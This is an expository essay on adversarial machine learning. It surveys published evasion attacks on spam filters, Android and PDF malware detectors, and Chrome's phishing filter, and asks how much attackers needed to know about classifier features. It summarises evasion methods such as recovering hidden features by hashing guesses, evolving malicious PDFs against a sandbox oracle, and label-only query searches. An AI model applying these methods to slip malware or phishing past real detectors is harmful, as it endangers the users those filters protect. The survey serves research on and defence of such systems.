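# Why attacks on classifiers with hand-designed features needed knowledge of the features, and attacks on deep learning from raw inputs did not

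## How an object becomes something a classifier can read

A classifier is a computer program that sorts objects into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, software into harmful and harmless, or photographs by what they show. Most classifiers today get their sorting rule from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the rule until it fits examples with known answers. Some people benefit when a classifier makes a mistake. A spammer, for example, has a reason to keep altering his emails until the filter lets them through. The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

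*Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces research on attacks against classifiers back to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while leaving it readable. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues studied deep networks, which pass numbers through many trained layers. They found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a network name the wrong object.

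The spam filters worked from measurements that people had picked in advance, such as word counts, while the image networks took in pixel values. A common claim is that attackers had to know the measurements to fool the spam filters but needed no such knowledge to fool the image networks. Whether this is right depends on how each classifier gets from the object to a decision.

### Two steps: the feature map and the model

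A learned rule works on numbers, so a classifier must first convert an object such as an email into numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this conversion as a function φ, the feature map. It takes a real object z and returns a vector x = φ(z), an ordered list of numbers that are the object's features. A model g then takes x and returns the decision, so the whole classifier is g(φ(z)). The real objects (emails, files, images) form the problem space, and the vectors form the feature space.

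A simple spam filter, with weights invented for this example, might use only five words. Its φ counts how often each of the five occurs in an email and ignores everything else, including the other words, word order, the sender and the layout. Its g multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 2. In the usual notation for linear models, this is g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is −2. The filter blocks the email as spam if the total is zero or more, and lets it through otherwise.

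Suppose this email arrives: "You are a winner! Click here to claim your free cruise. Click today." Its vector is (1, 1, 2, 0, 0), with the features in the same order as in the table. The last three columns show the vector after each of the spammer's three edits.

| Word | Weight | Original | "cruise" changed to "holiday" | "winner" changed to "w1nner" | "w1nner", plus a line about a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
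| free | +1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| winner | +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| click | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| meeting | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| invoice | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after subtracting 2 | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Decision | | spam | spam | spam | delivered |

Offering a holiday instead of a cruise changes the email but not the vector, so the total stays the same. The misspelling does change the vector, although a human reader barely notices it, and adding one mention of a meeting is then enough to get the email past the filter. Real spammers use both tricks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) give disguising typical spam words and inserting words from legitimate mail as the standard examples in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013.

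A spammer has two separate things to find out. The first is φ, which covers which five words the filter counts and how it counts them, including whether "w1nner" counts as "winner". The second is g, which consists of the five weights and the −2. A spammer with only the word list knows where to make changes but has to guess how much each one will affect the score. If he also has the weights, he can work out the smallest edit that gets past the filter. For a linear model, the weights are also the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input number changes.

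An image classifier has the same two steps, but the first does very little. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier's φ passes these 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to the model, perhaps after rescaling them. An attacker who wants to change the 1,500th number from 120 to 123 can change that colour value and save the picture. This doesn't work for the email, because countless different emails share the vector (1, 1, 2, 0, 0) and the vector doesn't contain their text. The difficulty of turning a wanted vector back into a real object is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it hardly arises with pixels.

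### Hand-designed and learned features

The five words are hand-designed features. A person chose them before training began, and training set only the weights. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that such systems were normally built this way for decades, with experts in the subject designing a feature extractor and a classifier learning from its output. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) dated this approach to the late 1950s and the Perceptron, an early learning machine. In deep learning, he said, the entire machine is trainable.

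A deep network still has features in this sense. Its early layers respond to things like edges, and later layers combine these into larger structures. But the network learns these features during training, and nobody lists them beforehand. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers, like the five weights above), trained to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 classes.

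This leaves some choice about where φ stops and g starts. Pierazzi and colleagues also count the features that a deep network computes internally as an implicit feature map. From here on, unless a source uses it differently, φ stops where the trained model starts, so learned features belong to g and an image network's φ is just the reading of pixels. This narrower use separates what people designed from what training produced.

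### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

All the edits in the table are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an object after training so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model. Judging how dangerous such an attack is requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues gave an early version with these three parts.

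An email that only just gets past the filter can be blocked after a small change to the filter. The last email in the table scores −0.5, but if the filter's owner subtracts 1 instead of 2, it scores +0.5 and the filter blocks it. Biggio and colleagues therefore define the attacker's goal as pushing the score as low as possible within the limits on his changes.

They list several kinds of knowledge separately, so knowing the features is only one of them: the training data, the feature representation (φ), the type of learning algorithm, the trained model with its weights, and any feedback from the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inside but may be able to submit objects and see the answers. An attack guided by those answers is a query attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,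 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same definitions and calls everything between white-box and black-box gray-box.

An attacker without the target's weights can also train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and develop the attack against it. If the attack also works on the target, it has transferred. Our spammer could collect a few thousand emails, count the five words in each, fit his own weights and look for an edit that gets past his own filter. He needs the word list if his surrogate is to use the same features as the target. The "limited knowledge" attacker in Biggio and colleagues' experiments likewise knows the feature representation and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained model nor its training data.

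The changes an attacker can make depend heavily on the kind of object. Biggio and colleagues give the example of harmful PDF files, where removing content is not feasible and adding content may change several features at once. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) points out that a change to an image only has to escape the human eye, while a change to a harmful program must leave it able to run and do its job. These constraints limit the attacker's capability rather than knowledge, so they apply even to an attacker who knows every feature of a malware detector.

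### The claim about raw data

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks on deep learning, that adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) in conventional machine learning "require knowledge of feature extraction", while deep learning "usually needs only ...". This compares what an attack requires with what a model takes in. They are clearer in a later passage, where they say that deep networks tend to work from raw input without handcrafted features, so attacks on them do not need feature selection, unlike attacks on conventional models.

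Official guidance still makes a similar point. Vassilev and colleagues say that the assumption of an attacker who knows the feature representation is important in applications where feature extraction comes before the model, such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. They say that the image domain is continuous and that gradient-based methods apply to it directly, but they don't draw the general conclusion about deep learning.

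Neither source sets the reasoning out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is this:

1. The model receives only φ(z), never the object z itself.
2. So an attacker who wants a different decision must change φ(z).
3. So the attacker must know φ.
4. When the model takes raw input, φ is trivial and everyone knows it.
5. So an attacker on a model with raw input needs no knowledge of features.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. If two objects have the same vector, the model must give them the same output, as it did with the cruise and the holiday. The attacker can't change g instead, because an evasion attack leaves the model as it is.

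Step 3 is much shakier, because an attacker can change φ(z) without knowing how φ works. Suppose the spammer opens an account behind the filter, sends himself a hundred rewordings and keeps the ones that arrive. He has changed φ(z) and may never learn which five words mattered. Biggio and Roli would reply that he still had some idea of what kind of thing the filter measures, so he had partial knowledge. How much of a disagreement this is depends on what "know" means, since having the exact word list is a lot more than suspecting that words matter. Knowing φ may also not be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that for software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker can't run it backwards from a vector to a program or use its gradient to work out how to change the program.

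Step 4 holds best for photographs, where even Biggio and Roli agree that the attacker knows the input features, since they are the pixels. But deep learning does not always work from raw input, and a deep model can sit behind a complicated feature map φ. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), which covers models that compare pieces of compiled code, describes their feature map as neither invertible nor differentiable, however deep the network behind it. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of attacks on detectors for Windows programs, says that φ is usually like this in problem-space attacks, which have to modify a real file. Yuan and colleagues allow for such models by writing "usually", but the five-step argument as stated does not.

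Step 4 faces a different objection if φ is taken in the broad sense. An image network's feature map then includes all its learned features and is not trivial. Pierazzi and colleagues note that such a map can be differentiable even where it is not invertible, and that the attacker can then propagate the gradient back through it to the pixels. On this account, the attack is easy because a gradient is available, and the absence of hand-designed features matters only insofar as it helps provide one.

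The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports. If the attacker must know φ, and everyone knows φ when it consists of reading pixels, then the attacker already has the knowledge he needs. This is weaker than saying he needs none, and the difference matters when the input looks raw but φ is not public. The conclusion also leaves out g. Yuan and colleagues state the claim more clearly when they define white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and training data. Such an attacker doesn't need to study the features, but he knows everything else about the model.

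## What an attacker had to know about hand-designed features

The argument about raw data depends on the claim that an attacker must know φ. With hand-designed features, an attacker can know a lot about φ and still lack something he needs. Published attacks differ widely in how much the attacker is assumed to know about φ at the start.

### Four degrees of feature knowledge

An attacker may know only the type of feature, meaning the aspect of an object that φ measures. Some malware detectors use static features, which they read from a program's code without running it. Others use dynamic features, which they record while the program runs.

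The attacker may also know the list of features, meaning which measurements of that type the detector takes. If φ(z) = (φ₁(z), …, φₙ(z)), he can then name what each φᵢ measures. He may know the computation as well, which is the exact rule by which φᵢ turns an object into a number. If he knows this rule for every feature, he can work out the vector of any object himself. Finally, he may know a feature's weight, which is part of g rather than φ, and can use it to judge whether the feature is worth changing.

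An attacker could know which words a spam filter used without knowing how it computed features from them. Suppose the spammer knows the words in the five-word spam filter but not whether it counts them or only checks whether each one occurs. His cruise email contains "click" twice. Deleting one "click" lowers the total from 3.5 to 2.5 if the filter counts words, but leaves it at 2.5 if the filter only checks for presence.

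Attackers face similar gaps in their knowledge of real detectors. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors that use an app's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Such a detector can treat each function separately or group functions by class, package or family, the broadest level. MaMaDroid, one of the detectors attacked in the paper, uses either 340 packages or 11 families. An attacker who knows only that a detector uses call graphs doesn't know which level it works at.

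Knowing a feature is also different from being able to change it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes R, the set of features the attacker can read, from W, the set he can write. For example, a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may take some of its features from public databases of flaws. An attacker can look those features up, but he doesn't control the databases. An attacker can also change a feature indirectly without knowing that it exists. A spammer who writes "w1nner" instead of "winner" lowers the count for "winner" whether or not he knows that the filter has one.

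### How threat models recorded feature knowledge

In the earliest work, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer has perfect information about the filter. Biggio and Roli keep this attacker in their scheme as a worst case, because such an attacker's success gives an upper bound on the damage to expect.

They write an attacker's knowledge as a tuple θ = (D, X, f, w) of the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker has to approximate. The limited-knowledge attacker described earlier is (D̂, X, f, ŵ), or (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) if he doesn't know the algorithm either. Only the "zero-knowledge" attacker, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), has a hat on X, so they remove knowledge of the features last. One practical reason for this order is that an attacker without φ can't train a surrogate on the target's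 features.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. They defined eight scenarios by whether the attacker has high or low knowledge of the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C), but studied only the four with high knowledge of the features (F, FT, FC and FTC). They wrote that an attacker who didn't know the features would have to deduce them from the classifier's results or measure directly how the results respond to changes in a file. They knew of no technique for either and left those scenarios to future work.

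An attacker did not need to know all the features. PDFrate used 202, but its documentation described only 135. Šrndić and Laskov reimplemented those 135 from the descriptions and refined them by comparing their results with the details PDFrate displayed for a set of test files. They found that this took time and expertise but considered it a small hurdle for a motivated attacker. Knowing only these features, they cut the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the training data and the type of classifier, the score fell only to about 28%.

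Later malware studies often assumed that the attacker knew the features. *Android HIV* (2018) describes four attackers who differ in whether they have the training data and whether they can query the detector. All four know the feature set, which the paper calls a widely adopted base assumption. In *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021), the attacker knows the target's features and pre-processing steps but nothing else, not even its outputs.

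Studies use the label "black-box" for attackers with different knowledge of the features. Suciu and colleagues point out that the black-box attacker in one earlier study knows the full feature representation, while the one in another has only the raw data. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) calls an attacker grey-box if they know the target's feature extraction method and black-box if they do not.

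The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers knowledge of features only briefly. Its examples of what a white-box attacker knows are the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training). They don't include features, though full knowledge must. The taxonomy mentions the feature representation only as something gray-box attackers are commonly assumed to know, and otherwise relies on the framework of Suciu and colleagues to describe these attackers. It has no separate category for an attacker who knows two thirds of the features, as with PDFrate, or who knows which features are used but not how they are computed. Two attacks can therefore both count as gray-box while assuming very different amounts of feature knowledge.

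### Guessing the features of an Android malware detector

In 2017, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha, in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, tested all eight combinations, including the four without feature knowledge. Their target was Drebin, a detector for Android apps that looks for six kinds of static features:

- permissions that the app requests
- API calls, which are requests to the Android system
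- the app's own components
- intents, which are kinds of message the app responds to
- hardware that the app uses
- network addresses in its code

Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if not, and the original training data produced about 545,000 features. The model is a linear support vector machine, which adds up weights as the spam filter does and flags the app if the total is zero or more. Drebin was not publicly available, so Abaid and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and data. Their copy caught 92% of malware, compared with 94% for the original.

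All eight attackers build their own versions of the detector and use them to rank features. They then remove the features that most suggest malware from a malicious app and add the ones that look most harmless. An attacker who lacks the training data uses 5,650 other apps, and one who doesn't know the algorithm uses logistic regression, another linear method. An attacker who doesn't know the feature set assumes that it consists of permissions and API calls, because earlier research had used those to detect Android malware.

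Abaid and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,010 malicious apps that their copy of Drebin detected, so the detection rate started at 100%. The table gives the lowest rate each attacker reached. The letters stand for data (D), features (F) and algorithm (A).

| Attacker | Training data | Feature set | Algorithm | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | known | known | known | 0% |
| DF | known | known | substitute | 0% |
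| DA | known | guessed | known | 0% |
| D | known | guessed | substitute | 0% |
| FA | substitute | known | known | 0% |
| F | substitute | known | substitute | 0% |
| A | substitute | guessed | known | 12% |
| None | substitute | guessed | substitute | 12% |

Knowing either the feature set or the training data was enough to reduce detection to zero. Attackers DA and D did so with only a guess at the features. Feature knowledge affected these minimum detection rates only when the attacker lacked the training data, and even then the blind attacker got 88% of the apps past detection.

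Knowing the features mattered more when attackers could remove features but not add any. Attacker D then got no lower than 55%, while FA and F both got below 30%. This is probably because an attacker who guesses that the features are API calls and permissions doesn't think to disguise components or network addresses. An attacker who can also add features can make up for this by adding harmless API calls, which Drebin does use.

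The 12% comes with large reservations. "Blind" overstates the attacker's ignorance, because both kinds of features he guessed, permissions and API calls, are among the six that Drebin uses, though he missed the other four. Abaid and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and explain that Drebin extracts so many features that they couldn't find a set entirely outside it. They also note that a real attacker may have to work with features unrelated to the target's. The substitute data were also close to the real data, since their 1,788 malicious apps came from Drebin's own collection, though not from the part that trained the copy.

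Abaid and colleagues made almost all their changes to feature vectors, switching ones to zeros and zeros to ones without editing the apps themselves. Because Android requires an app to declare its permissions, hardware and intents, in some settings they did not let the attacker remove those features. They also modified one real malicious app, disguising 15 features in its code until their copy of Drebin classified it as harmless. This shows that such an edit is possible, but not how often it would work on the other thousand apps.

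The results also depended on the model. Abaid and colleagues repeated the attacks on a version of Drebin that used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Attackers who had to guess the features had very little success against it, and the blind attacker's best attempt left detection at 78%. This is the study's best evidence that knowing the features matters. But even before any attack, the forest was a poor detector. It caught only 4% of malware when trained on the original Drebin data, and just 50% when trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

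When the classifier was a neural network, knowing the features helped only the attackers who also had the training data. Among those without the data, the attacker who guessed the features did better than the one who knew them. Abaid and colleagues suggest that the smaller, guessed set happened to work better with the substitute data, and they warn that nobody could have predicted this. They attacked the network only through simpler surrogate models, on the grounds that a neural network doesn't provide feature weights that a person can interpret. But an attacker can rank the features with the network's gradient instead.

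### Knowing the names but not the computation

Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) used the gradient this way in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*. They worked at the security company McAfee and attacked one of its malware detectors, a neural network with four layers. Each of its 491 features was the number of times a particular API call appeared in a Windows program's log, rescaled to a value between 0 and 1. Without an attack, the detector caught about 88% of the malware in a test set. An attacker with full access to the network could reduce that to 9.9% by changing 12 features.

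Huang and colleagues then denied the attacker access to the network and its training data, so he had to train his own network. When he knew the exact 491 features, the attack transferred well to the target, and changing just two features lowered the target's detection rate to 14.7%.

In a second version, the attacker knew that the features were API calls but not how the detector turned them into numbers. His own network took as input only whether each call appeared. The altered examples fooled that network easily, but the real detector still caught 69.5% of them. Being wrong about the conversion alone made the attack much less effective.

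In a live test on a single program, a security researcher added one API call to the source code, and the detector's confidence that the program was malware fell from 98.43% to 88.88%. When the researcher added the same call eight times, the confidence fell to zero. An attacker relying on a model that recorded only whether a call was present would have had no reason to add it more than once, because the repeats would not have changed that model's output. The study's other figures come from changing feature vectors rather than programs, and they concern one company's detector, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

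### Recovering the features of Google's phishing filter

The makers of PDFrate had described most of their features publicly. Commercial developers often keep theirs secret, and Suciu and colleagues note that the security industry relies more on hiding features than on hiding algorithms. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues showed in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* how a determined attacker can get around this secrecy. They attacked a filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users at the time. The filter detected phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. It ran on each user's own computer, where Liang and colleagues could observe how it operated.

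The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules. The first rule was a constant, and each of the others combined between one and four features. For a given web page, the filter computed

L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · (Vᵢ,₁ × … × Vᵢ,ₙᵢ), with i running from 2 to 2,130,

where Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of features in it, and each V is the value of one feature, between 0 and 1. Because the values are multiplied together, a rule contributes nothing if any of its features is missing from the page. The final score was eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ), which always lies between 0 and 1. If it reached 0.5, Chrome sent the page's address to Google for a further check. Below that, it treated the page as legitimate.

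Liang and colleagues could read all 2,130 weights from the computer's memory, but Google had hidden the 1,009 different features by storing them only as hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to reverse a good one. The filter could still use the hashes by hashing each page's features and looking for matches. The weights alone were little use to an attacker, who might see that a certain rule lowered L by 1.27 without knowing what a page had to contain to trigger it.

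Google publishes the source code of Chromium, the development version of Chrome, so Liang and colleagues could read how the features were computed. The features were phrases of one to five words and properties of the page's address, structure and links. Knowing this made it practical to guess the features by hashing large collections of real addresses and ordinary text and seeing which results matched the hidden list.

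They recovered 14 features directly while extracting the model. Of the remaining features, they guessed 426 of the 563 that involved addresses and 375 of the 432 that were phrases. With these 815 of the 1,009 features (80.8%), they could read 1,807 of the rules completely (84.8%) and another 196 in part. They could not read the other 127 at all. Of the 100 rules that counted most strongly in a page's favour, they could fully read 77.

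Liang and colleagues then altered 100 real phishing pages, either by adding features that lowered the score or by removing features that raised it. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter in the then-current version of Chrome. When they added features of the page's structure, they needed 2.2 additions on average and never more than six. Adding six phrases to a copy of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. The altered pages were working web pages, so the result doesn't have the weakness of the Drebin experiment. But it covers only this one filter, and Chrome also checked addresses against lists of known phishing pages.

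The attackers never identified about a fifth of the features, yet every page still got through. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know all of φ, even when it is hand-designed and someone has tried to hide it. He may need only a few features that he can change and that carry enough weight. However, every page got through by means of features that Liang and colleagues had first identified, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could succeed without identifying any.

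### Whether the attacker needs the features at all

Some researchers have claimed that an attacker can evade a classifier without knowing anything about it, as long as he can submit objects to it and see its answers. Biggio and Roli reply that such an attacker still has partial knowledge, because he needs some idea of which edits will change the features. Without that, they argue, he can neither affect the output nor learn anything from the answers. In their example, a detector uses dynamic features, so an attacker could insert any amount of code that never runs without changing the detector's decision.

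This convincingly describes what successful attackers know by the end. It gives less support to the claim that they must know φ beforehand, since Biggio and Roli themselves say that the attacker knows the kind of features "or has to get to know" it. If "knowing φ" means only having some idea of which edits will change φ(z), then step 3 of the argument about raw data adds very little to step 2, that the attacker must change φ(z).

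Later attacks on Android detectors have started with about this much knowledge. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attacker knows that the target uses a function call graph, but not at which level or how it turns the graph into a vector. He relies on the detector's output, which is only "benign" or "malicious". The attack had an average success rate above 99.9% against 32 detection systems. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes another attack, EvadeDroid, as succeeding with minimal knowledge of the features. Šrndić and Laskov had set aside scenarios of this kind in 2014.

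Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that many earlier studies overestimated such success rates, because they checked that an altered app could install and start but not that it still worked as intended. They also expect attacks that alter only a few kinds of app component, including the one by Li and colleagues, to work poorly against detectors with different or broader feature sets. If so, knowing the type of feature still matters a great deal, since an attack built for call graphs may fail against a detector that uses something else.

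Scano and colleagues' own attack alters several kinds of component. It reached high evasion rates against four detectors with different feature sets, but it cut the number of detections by only about half on VirusTotal, a website that runs many commercial antivirus products on each uploaded file. Those products are probably the closest of the attack's targets to a detector whose features the attacker doesn't know.

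Someone attacking a neural network that classifies photographs already knows its features, because they are the pixels. Abaid and colleagues looked for earlier attacks by completely blind attackers and found only ones tested on neural networks for images, where the feature set is "implicitly known". A successful black-box attack on an image network is therefore no evidence that an attacker can succeed without knowing the features.

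## Using the classifier's answers in place of feature knowledge

Liang and colleagues identified features of Google's phishing filter before using them. An attacker who can't identify the features may still be able to submit objects to the classifier and see how it responds. He edits a real object, submits it, keeps the edit if the answer improves, and tries another. He doesn't need to work out φ, because the classifier computes φ(z) for each object z he submits.

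### What an answer tells the attacker

Suppose the spammer with the cruise email doesn't know which five words the filter counts. If he can see the filter's score, he has score feedback. Changing "winner" to "w1nner" lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5, so he keeps the change even though the filter still blocks the email. If he can see only whether the email arrives, he has label-only feedback, and the same edit seems to achieve nothing. With no feedback, he has to guess which edits will help.

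The spammer learns more from label-only feedback when an email is close to the threshold. An email containing "free" once and "click" once scores 0.5, so the filter only just blocks it. Adding "invoice" lowers the score to −0.5 and the email arrives, while adding "holiday" makes no difference. Without seeing a score, the spammer has learned that "invoice" helps him. If he had added it to the original cruise email, the score would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.5 and the filter would still have blocked the email, so he would have learned nothing.

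### Finding good words for spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much such answers help an attacker. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, which weights each feature by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. Both filters add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, as the five-word filter does, but they had almost 290,000 features.

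The attacker tried to get spam through by adding words typical of legitimate email. When the attacker couldn't query the filter, adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Lowd and Meek calculated that 112 words from the best source of ordinary English would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 words from the best source for maximum entropy would do the same there. But the best source for one filter was the worst for the other, and an attacker without feedback can't tell which to use. With the wrong source, the attacker would need 257 words for naive Bayes and 735 for maximum entropy.

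An attacker who could see only whether the filter blocked an email first looked for two emails that differed by one word, one blocked and one let through. He then added dictionary words to the blocked email, one at a time, to see which got it delivered. A quick search stopped once it had found enough of these good words, while a thorough one looked for the strongest. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through.

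| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Test emails | Words, maximum entropy | Test emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how much spam they help deliver. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Their figures slightly understate the number of queries needed, because all 23,000 dictionary words in their tests had some weight in the filters, whereas a real spammer would waste some queries on words that the filter ignored.

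### Finding the cheapest edit

In a second paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how close an attacker could get to the smallest change that works. They write c(x) = 1 if the classifier blocks the vector x and c(x) = 0 if it lets x through. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse x is for the attacker than the message he would ideally send. The lowest cost he can hope for is

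MAC(c, a) = min a(x), taken over all x with c(x) = 0.

The attacker starts with one example that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and can query the classifier for the label of any other example x. The adversarial classifier reverse engineering problem is to find the lowest-cost x that the classifier lets through. Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers learnable if the attacker can always do this with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. A weaker version only requires an x whose cost is within a factor k of the minimum.

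For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, they proved that even finding out whether a given feature can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can always find an edit that makes at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the whole classifier. He starts with the email that gets through and makes it more like his spam by undoing one difference or replacing two with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

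However, this theorem addresses only the attacker's ignorance of g. The attacker submits vectors, so he must already know how to produce the vector he wants. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the mapping from object to vector may be hard to determine in some domains, but they set that problem aside.

Their experiment relaxed the assumption a little. The attacker knew only some of the filter's almost 290,000 features, either 23,000 English words or one of two lists of 1,000. To find his starting pair, he could also change any other word in the body of the two emails. Lowd and Meek ran each combination 1,000 times and reported these medians:

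| Words known | Filter | Changes | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

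An attacker who knew roughly 0.3% of the features needed only a few more changes than one who knew 23 times as many, and he used far fewer queries because he had fewer words to test. It made little difference whether his words were common or random. The worst runs took many more queries, almost 6.5 million in one case, but the attacker never made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a starting pair. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from different emails would usually solve this problem.

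### Evolving PDF files

A spammer can add a word to an email without breaking it, but editing a malicious PDF may stop the attack inside it from working. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) therefore checked whether the attack in each edited file still worked. They targeted Šrndić and Laskov's copy of PDFrate, built from its 135 documented features, and Hidost, which looks for 6,087 paths through a PDF's internal tree of objects, such as pages and fonts. Hidost's designers had meant it to resist evasion, and their own strongest attack raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

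Xu and colleagues used genetic programming, a form of trial and error modelled on evolution. Starting from one malicious PDF, their program made 48 variants by randomly deleting objects, or by inserting or replacing them using objects from three harmless PDFs. It submitted each variant to the classifier for a score. An oracle tested whether the variant was still malicious by opening it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a vulnerable PDF reader, and checking whether it still tried to contact the same internet addresses. The program replaced variants that had stopped working, kept those with the most harmless-looking scores and edited them again, for up to 20 generations. It also reused sequences of edits that had worked on earlier files.

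The search succeeded for all 500 malicious files against both classifiers. On one desktop computer running 16 virtual machines, it took less than six days for PDFrate (an average of 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file). The sandbox took up most of that time. The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980, and most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. Xu and colleagues argue that this selection doesn't undermine the result, since a real attacker could easily design a check for his own malware.

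In one case, inserting ordinary pages lowered a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The most influential change was to the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Most of the malware in PDFrate's training data had no fonts, because its makers had not bothered to include text. The search exploited this even though it had no information that PDFrate counted fonts.

It did rely on what Xu and colleagues call "rough knowledge" of the likely features. They edited the structure of the PDFs because both classifiers use structural features, and they note that a classifier based on the JavaScript code inside a PDF would have required edits to that code. They also tested the files that evaded each classifier against the other. Those made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but those made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two. The PDFrate edits changed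 many of PDFrate's features but barely affected the paths that Hidost uses as features. An attacker who can't query the real target can therefore do very badly if the practice target has different features.

### Searching with only "accept" or "reject"

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the classifier's scores might make their attack infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang showed in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) that an attacker could evade a classifier without seeing its scores. Their program edits a file at random, one step at a time, until the classifier accepts the file and the file is no longer malicious. The attack succeeds if the classifier accepts the file before the malware stops working. For example, if the classifier first accepts the file after three edits and the malware breaks after five, the version after three edits evades the classifier and still works.

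If r is larger than m, the difference m − r still shows how close the attempt came to succeeding. This gives the attacker a score derived from yes-or-no answers, which he can use to compare files, keep the most promising ones and continue from there. He doesn't have to query the classifier after every edit, because a binary search finds the point where its answer changes.

This attack, EvadeHC, also evaded retrained versions of both classifiers with all 500 files that Xu and colleagues had used. Against PDFrate, it needed an average of at most 494 queries for most files and up to 786 for the hardest ones. It needed at least 427 queries against Hidost.

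Dang and colleagues then made both classifiers stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. Against the strictest PDFrate, EvadeHC succeeded for 35% of files, compared with 26% for the method of Xu and colleagues, which used the classifiers' scores. Against the strictest Hidost, EvadeHC succeeded for 62% and the older method for 50%. Dang and colleagues suggest that their own score is more informative because it also reflects how soon edits break the malware. However, they left out the part of the older method's original design that reused edits that had worked on other files.

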